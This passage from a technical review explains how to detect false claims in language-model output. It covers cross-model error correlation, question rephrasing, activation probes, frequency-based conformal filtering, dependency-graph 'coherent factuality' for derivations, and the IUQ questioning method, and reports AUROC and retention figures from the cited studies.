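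How often a second model repeats the first model's errors depends on which models are paired. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond. Among pairs of samples in which at least one was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the model pairs.

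Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasts aren't factual claims, and an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

How much a second model helps depends on how many of the first model's errors it shares. In the earlier example with stubborn errors, a claim that all five samples supported had an 11% chance of being false. Suppose a second model supports 90% of the true claims with that score but only 10% of the false ones. A claim that it also supports then has about a 1% chance of being false. If it supports 40% of the false claims, the chance is about 5%. The second model is useful in both cases, but an evaluator should measure the overlap in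 errors on labelled claims before relying on that model.

### Rephrasing the question

A check that takes less compute is to ask the same model the question in different words. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether 3691 is prime. It repeatedly answered no, giving as the reason that 7 divides the number. But when asked whether 3691 has any factors other than itself and one, it correctly identified the number as prime.

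In tests with GPT-3.5, ten rephrased questions raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about US senators. These datasets make the method look better than it is, because every number was prime, the true answer about every senator was no, and the false answers were synthetic. A rephrasing that just pushed the model toward "yes" on primes would score almost perfectly without showing that the model knew anything about primes.

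The gains were smaller on answers that GPT-3.5 had generated itself. AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions. Performance improved little beyond five rephrasings, and the researchers suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

They also tried adding a second model. On HotpotQA, adding the open model Guanaco-33B raised AUROC to 0.880, but on Natural Questions it did worse than rephrasing alone. On the senator questions, both second models they tried often refused to answer and so missed most of the false answers. A refusal should count as missing evidence, not as agreement or disagreement.

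Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give another reason to vary the prompt's wording. They found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, which covers medical questions. Repeated samples from a single prompt miss this variation. But Ganesh and Shokri also found that existing detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness, so a misconception that the model repeats under every wording would still pass.

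Rephrasing is harder to apply to long text. "Write a biography of the botanist" and "Describe the botanist's life" differ in wording, but neither is a question about who discovered the orchid. An evaluator could ask a separate question about each claim, but scores based on such questions ranked claims poorly in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues propose having a second model read the answer instead of writing its own. Their method trains a probe on each model's activations and takes a weighted average of the two probes' error scores. On Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, this cross-model probe raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 when the training data also came from SciQ, and from 0.73 to 0.83 when it came from TriviaQA. The second model processes the answer only once, which takes much less computation than generating more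 samples.

The researchers recommend adding a larger second model from a different family, though their results suggest that size matters more than family. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. With second models of about 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama.

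The probe on the large Llama model did almost as well alone, at 0.874. It needs only the answer's text from the model being checked, so it could check commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. However, it requires labelled answers for training and a second model with accessible activations.

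## True claims that score low, and claims that depend on each other

Frequency scoring also fails by giving true claims low scores. Suppose the model never contradicts the botanist's term in Leeds but mentions it in only one biography in five. In a set of five samples, there is a 33% chance that none mentions it and a less than 1% chance that at least four do. Drawing more samples would not help, because the score would settle near 0.2.

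### When silence counts as doubt

Unsigned votes treat silence the same as contradiction, and signed votes fix that part of the problem. A claim that one sample supports and four contradict has an unsigned score of 0.2, the same as the Leeds claim, but a signed score of −0.6. A threshold of 0 on the signed score would delete the contradicted claim and keep the Leeds claim.

But signed votes don't raise the teaching post's score, which stays far below the scores of facts that every biography includes. They also can't distinguish it from an invented post that one other sample happens to repeat, since each has one supporting vote and no contradictions. A conformal threshold has to be higher than the scores of the false claims in most labelled answers, so it will usually delete both claims.

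Bouchard and colleagues got better rankings when they counted silence against a claim than when they ignored it. Silence is therefore a useful warning on average, even though it is misleading for minor true claims. An evaluator can at least report the two kinds of low score separately. "One supports, four silent" means that the samples hardly tested the claim, while "one supports, four contradict" means that the model gives conflicting accounts. Asking the model directly would test the Leeds claim properly, provided the question has only one right answer.

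### What filtering leaves of an answer

Mohri and Hashimoto published texts from before and after filtering that show how this changes an answer. GPT-4 wrote the biographies below, which were then filtered by frequency so that 80% of answers should contain no false claim.

| Subject | What the filter kept | What it deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sharad Kumar, para-athlete | Birth date and place, "numerous medals", a bronze at the Tokyo Paralympics | His polio, three other medals with their years and events, his personal best |
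| Katsunosuke Hori, voice actor | That he works in anime and video games | Birth date and place, three titles, his dubbing of Gandalf |
| Zelma Wilson, architect | That she was an American architect | Her dates, her firm, her work with solar energy, two named buildings |

Most of GPT-4's biographies contained errors, so some of these deletions were probably right. An example from the Natural Questions data, with a 90% target, shows more clearly that the filter can delete true claims. When asked who acts in *Fast & Furious*, GPT-4 listed 20 roles. The filter kept the first 14 and deleted the last six, including Kurt Russell as Mr. Nobody and Helen Mirren as Magdalene Shaw. All six were correct, but they probably scored low because other samples gave shorter lists.

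General claims survive filtering because more samples entail them. Any sample that lists several medals supports "he has won numerous medals", even if no two samples list the same ones. Each specific medal is supported only by the samples that name it, and some of the support for the general claim may come from samples whose medals are invented. Retention figures don't show the loss of detail, because they count "she was an architect" and the name of a building she designed as one claim each.

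Deleting claims one at a time can also remove information that the remaining claims depend on. The filtered text says that Kumar took up the high jump "despite his condition", but the filter deleted the sentence naming the condition.

### Low scores from splitting and matching

Even when the samples agree with a claim, a poor split or a mistaken judge can lower its score.

Splitting can remove context a claim needs, as happened to about 3% of the claims Bouchard and colleagues checked. If a claim reads "the company closed a year later", a judge can't identify the company or the year, so it will tend to conclude that a sample doesn't mention the closure even when it does.

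Splitting can also stop too early, leaving two facts in one claim. *IUQ* gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan". A sample supports this claim only if it contains both the year and the city. If 80% of samples give the year and 60% give the city, independently, only 48% support the claim. If the city is wrong, the filter deletes the correct year along with it.

A correct date or number can score low when some samples state it less precisely. Suppose an answer says a bridge opened on 14 May 1932, and two of five samples give the full date while the other three say only "1932". No sample contradicts the claim, but it scores 0.4 under strict entailment. Splitting it into a year and a day would give the year a score of 1.0 and leave only the day at 0.4. A judge might also misread "1932" as contradicting the full date, which would lower a signed score further.

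Finally, the judge may miss support that a sample expresses in other words. None of these studies counts how many true claims score low for each reason, but *IUQ* offers indirect evidence about this last one. It tested frequency scoring with two judges of entailment, an NLI classifier and the language model itself. Across the five open models tested with both, the average AUROC on biographies was 0.71 with the classifier and 0.85 with the language model. On LongFact, a set of prompts about topics in the arts, science and history, the averages were 0.65 and 0.73.

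The gap on biographies is large, but it partly reflects cases where the classifier wrongly marked claims as supported. A good classifier can do better, as the one used by Bouchard and colleagues did on biographies written by other models. An evaluator should therefore compare a few dozen low-scoring claims with the samples before attributing the scores to the model.

### Derivations

The facts in a biography are mostly separate, whereas each step of a derivation usually depends on earlier steps. A correct step can score low because the other samples solved the problem another way. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a solution with 12 correct steps that used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to the sum and product of its roots. The model rarely used this method, so key steps appeared in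 none of the samples and scored 0. A frequency-based filter with a 94% target kept none of the 12 steps.

The filter can also keep a step after deleting the step it depends on. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's problems asks for the sum of all integers with |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 wrongly chose −7 and 7 and answered 0. The filter deleted the false claim that these two integers meet the conditions, but kept the statement that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. Because that statement is correct, the filtered answer counts as free of error, but a reader would take 0 as the solution.

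### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, set a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it, so even a true claim fails if a premise it needs is missing.

The method starts with a dependency graph. GPT-4o takes the question and the list of claims, and draws an arrow from one claim to another if the second relies on the first. The graph doesn't show which claims are true. It also links false claims to the false claims they rely on, so the filter removes them together.

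Each claim's score is the fraction of five further GPT-4 responses that contain it. One variant averages this fraction with the median fraction for all the claims that depend on it, directly or indirectly. A claim that appears in few responses can therefore score higher if the claims that depend on it recur. The filter deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, then every claim that depends on a deleted one.

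The table shows a made-up derivation, in which steps with nothing resting on them keep their own frequency.

| Step | Rests on | Frequency | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.4, claim-by-claim filtering keeps steps 1, 3 and 4 but drops step 2, which step 3 depends on. Filtering with the graph and the same frequencies keeps only steps 1 and 4. With the adjusted scores, step 2 passes the threshold, so filtering keeps the whole derivation.

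The threshold comes from labelled problems, as in ordinary conformal filtering, but an error now means a surviving set of steps that is not coherently factual. If people judge whole sets, the guarantee holds even when the graphs are poor. That takes a lot of labelling, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also had annotators label each step once, asking whether it would be true if everything it rests on were true. These labels depend on the graph, but on MATH, thresholds set with them still met the target when people judged each filtered solution as a whole.

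On those competition problems, claim-by-claim filtering fell short of its target under the stricter standard. The graph method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of the claims at 85% coherent factuality. A simpler fix is to filter claim by claim and then delete any step left without its premises. That also produces coherent answers, but it exceeds the factuality target and so removes more text than the user's chosen error rate requires.

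The coherent answers were easier to check. When GPT-4o graded filtered solutions, it reported an error that wasn't there in 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of the others. The coherent answers were also a better starting point for a second attempt. GPT-4 initially got 28% of the problems wrong. When it completed solutions filtered with a 95% target, its error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the claim-by-claim one.

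The coherent filter did not produce more complete solutions than the claim-by-claim filter. With a 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs from each method contained a correct final answer. One problem asks for the smallest number in a function's domain. The claim-by-claim filter kept the correct answer, 11/2, but deleted the inequality it follows from, while the coherent filter kept the inequality and deleted the answer.

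The method depends on having a usable graph. The researchers checked ten graphs from each model, and all ten by GPT-4o met their definition, but only four of the ten by Llama-3.1-70B did. GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions. For the FActScore biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person don't follow from one another in a fixed order. Coherent factuality therefore doesn't help with the lost details in biographies.

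### Keeping more of a derivation

Losses were much heavier in later tests with a stricter target. Hittesdorf and colleagues applied the coherent filter to GPT-5 mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems, which averaged 7.3 steps each. With frequency scores and a 97% target, the filter kept an average of only 0.73 steps per solution.

They replaced frequency with a learned score that combines up to 30 features, including frequency, a step's position and its connections in the graph. They trained it to keep as many true steps as possible, smoothing the filter's sharp cut-offs as Cherian and colleagues had done. At the 97% target, the learned score raised retention to 1.76 steps, although the share of coherent answers was up to half a percentage point below the target. In the solution that used Vieta's formulas, it kept 9 of the 12 steps.

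That rescue is a little worrying because one of the nine steps had a frequency of 0 and got most of its score from its position and its connections to other steps. Neither shows that a step is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the learned score might not carry over to solutions that are well structured but wrong. On FELM, a set of shorter reasoning and knowledge problems, plain frequency sometimes kept more steps.

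Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, report that coherent filtering kept an average of 17% of the claims on world-knowledge questions, and often none. Their own method checks the derivation as it grows and stops when the estimated risk of an error passes a threshold. Each added step carries a penalty large enough that the estimate should only rise. With a 90% target, the method still kept only 35% of the steps on MATH and 25% on the world-knowledge questions.

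They also offer a different guarantee, in which the user can require that 90% of answers keep every true step, rather than that 90% contain no false one. Wang and colleagues found that this removed only 4% to 10% of the steps and left an average of about half a false step per answer. This guarantee suits a reader who will check the result anyway and would rather see a doubtful step than miss a correct one.

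### When an early error shapes later claims

In prose, a false claim can make later false claims more likely, because a model generates each word based on the text so far. *IUQ* describes five responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote about Rory Byrne, a car designer. Three described him as an Irish architect. One of these then credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards that fit that career, and all 11 of its claims were false.

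Three of the five responses, counting the one being scored, claimed that he was an architect, so that claim had a frequency of 0.6. Six of the more specific invented details, including the firm and the awards, seem to have appeared in no other response. Besides the profession, the claims with the most support were vague, such as that he was a strong advocate for sustainability in design. The three responses agreed on these because they shared a false premise.

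To detect this, *IUQ* questions the model about each claim separately:

1. The model writes up to three questions about the claim and answers each several times without seeing the biography.
2. It estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the biography. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness, F.
3. Each claim receives a penalty that includes a shrinking share of the penalties for earlier claims:

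   W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over every claim j up to and including i.

4. The penalty adjusts the claim's frequency score.

When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.17 and its own penalty was 0.83. If λ were set to halve the carried penalty with each claim, the second claim would inherit a penalty of 0.42 and the third 0.21.

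The printed formula for the last step defines uncertainty as frequency multiplied by the penalty, which would make well-supported claims look more uncertain. In the text, low faithfulness instead reduces the credit that a claim gets for its frequency, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text or the released code.

Across six models, with 50 subjects in each dataset, *IUQ* raised the average AUROC over frequency alone from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. Most of the gain came from the questions. In a test on four of the models, passing penalties on to later claims added only about 0.006 on biographies and 0.005 on LongFact. Much of the gain on biographies came from one model, Gemma-3. Letting penalties accumulate without shrinking did worse than not passing them on. That would make sense if many claims after an error are still true, since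 the carried penalty lowers their scores too.

Another test compared the answers with the claims after the one being scored instead of those before it. AUROC fell by 0.010 to 0.035 on biographies, which *IUQ* takes as evidence that errors carry over from earlier claims to later ones. But this test also left out the claim itself, which the answers were meant to check, and that omission may explain some of the drop.

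The extra questioning uses 47% more tokens than graph scoring if the count includes labelling claims as true or false, as the paper's does. An evaluator who only wants scores doesn't need those labels, and without them the increase is about 81%.
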